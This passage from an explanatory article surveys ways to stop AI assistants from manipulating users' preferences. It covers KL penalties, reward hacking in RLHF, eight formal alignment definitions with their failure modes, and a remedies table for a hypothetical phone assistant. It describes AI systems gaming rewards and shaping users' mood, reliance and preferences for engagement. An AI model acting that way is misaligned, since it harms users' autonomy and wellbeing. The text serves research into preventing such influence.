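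A trusted policy is also hard to find. If the starting model already flatters people, staying close to it preserves the flattery. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify a deeper problem with starting models that only predict what a trusted person would do: an unsure predictor must give some probability to things the person would never do, and an advanced system can then do them for a small penalty. Their proof concerns idealised predictors, and they acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly, though their experiment with a language model suggests it may matter in practice. They propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

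*Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends limiting how much the system changes the situations it ends up in, rather than how much it changes the probabilities of its actions. This could catch a small change in wording that leads to many more conversations at three in the morning. But a company can compare only the situations it records, so it would still miss an effect on mood that doesn't show up in its logs.

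Some developers now leave out the KL penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives one reason. Training with an ordinary reward model worked much better with the KL penalty, but training with a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers worked better without it. That comparison measured how often the trained model's answers beat another model's, not its influence on users. A company that drops the penalty for this reason would also give up a loose check on influence channels it hasn't listed.

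The check did not cover other programs. If a separate scheduler picks the hour of a notification, changing the hour doesn't change the language model's divergence. The company would also have to apply the limit to the scheduler's choices.

### Which influence to allow

Even a company that could measure every channel perfectly would still have to decide which changes to prevent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this question by assuming that the designer knows exactly what a person would want in every state of mind and how the system moves them from one state to another. They compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise.

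| Definition | What the system maximises | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, judged by the person's preferences at that moment | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The whole period, judged by the person's preferences at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The whole period, judged by the person's preferences at the start | Locks people into old preferences and may make them miserable |
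| Natural shifts reward | Each moment, judged by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences on their natural path | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
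| Privileged reward | The preferences the designer considers correct | Requires a moral choice, and can still move people away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | The best available outcome among policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as having no system | May allow only doing nothing |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" finds that each definition of alignment it examines either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids harm to any version of the person. In one example, though, Bob wants opposite things as a believer and as an unbeliever, so the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

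They class both the 2022 preference penalty and the path-specific objective as forms of natural shifts reward, so both share its weakness. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although being one would make him unhappy. Left alone, he would keep this longing but never act on it. A system that judges by these natural preferences will push him into poetry, which he then comes to hate. The system changes what he wants even though it has no incentive to do so.

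A designer also cannot determine the right answer from the data alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence, depending on the story. If the example involved an exercise programme that Bob dislikes at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, most people would want the system to encourage him.

Kanwal and Tran suggest combining several constraints instead of choosing one definition. Along with the cap on influence, they would require that people endorse the result when they look back on it. On its own, the endorsement requirement has the same weakness as final reward, because the assistant may have shaped the judgement, but the cap limits how far it could have done so. They leave open how to set the limits. For a real assistant, someone has to write down which changes are acceptable on each subject. With a medicine, for example,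 people might learn about its side effects but not grow fonder of its maker.

### Matching remedies to channels

For the imaginary phone assistant, the easiest steps are to use a fixed goodbye, let users pick the notification hour and remove the reward bonus for returning within a week. Users would hardly miss anything, and the company would need no new data. The company should use the randomised experiments to study wording, because fixed wording everywhere would make the assistant much worse. It should keep a KL penalty as a loose check on unlisted channels, and use a survey with a holdout to decide whether to release each major version. A path-specific objective makes sense only once the company has a simulator that predicts mood and reliance reasonably well.

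Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, and that simple methods may be enough for a product whose influence is small and brief. A train-timetable assistant with no memory hardly needs a three-month survey, while a companion app that people use every night does.

In the table, "in part" means that the remedy weakens the assistant's use of a channel without reliably stopping it.

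| Remedy | Framing | Timing | Emotional state | Contacts | Life elsewhere | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the channel to the model | Yes, with randomised wording | Yes, with randomised hours | If a panel reports its mood | If contacts answer surveys | If users share outside data | If a panel answers for months |
| Penalise measured shifts | Yes | Yes | If the survey asks | If whole towns take part | If the survey asks | If the survey asks |
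| Fix wording and hours | For set messages | Yes | In part | No | No | In part |
| Leave engagement out of the reward | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| Path-specific objective | If it acts through a protected state | If it acts through a protected state | If protected | If the simulator includes them | If the simulator includes it | If protected |
| Cap on preference change | If the company measures choices directly | If the company measures choices directly | If the cap includes mood | If it also covers contacts | If the company measures choices there | If the cap includes reliance |
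| Stay close to a trusted policy | In part | Only if it covers the scheduler | In part | In part | In part | In part, and less each month |
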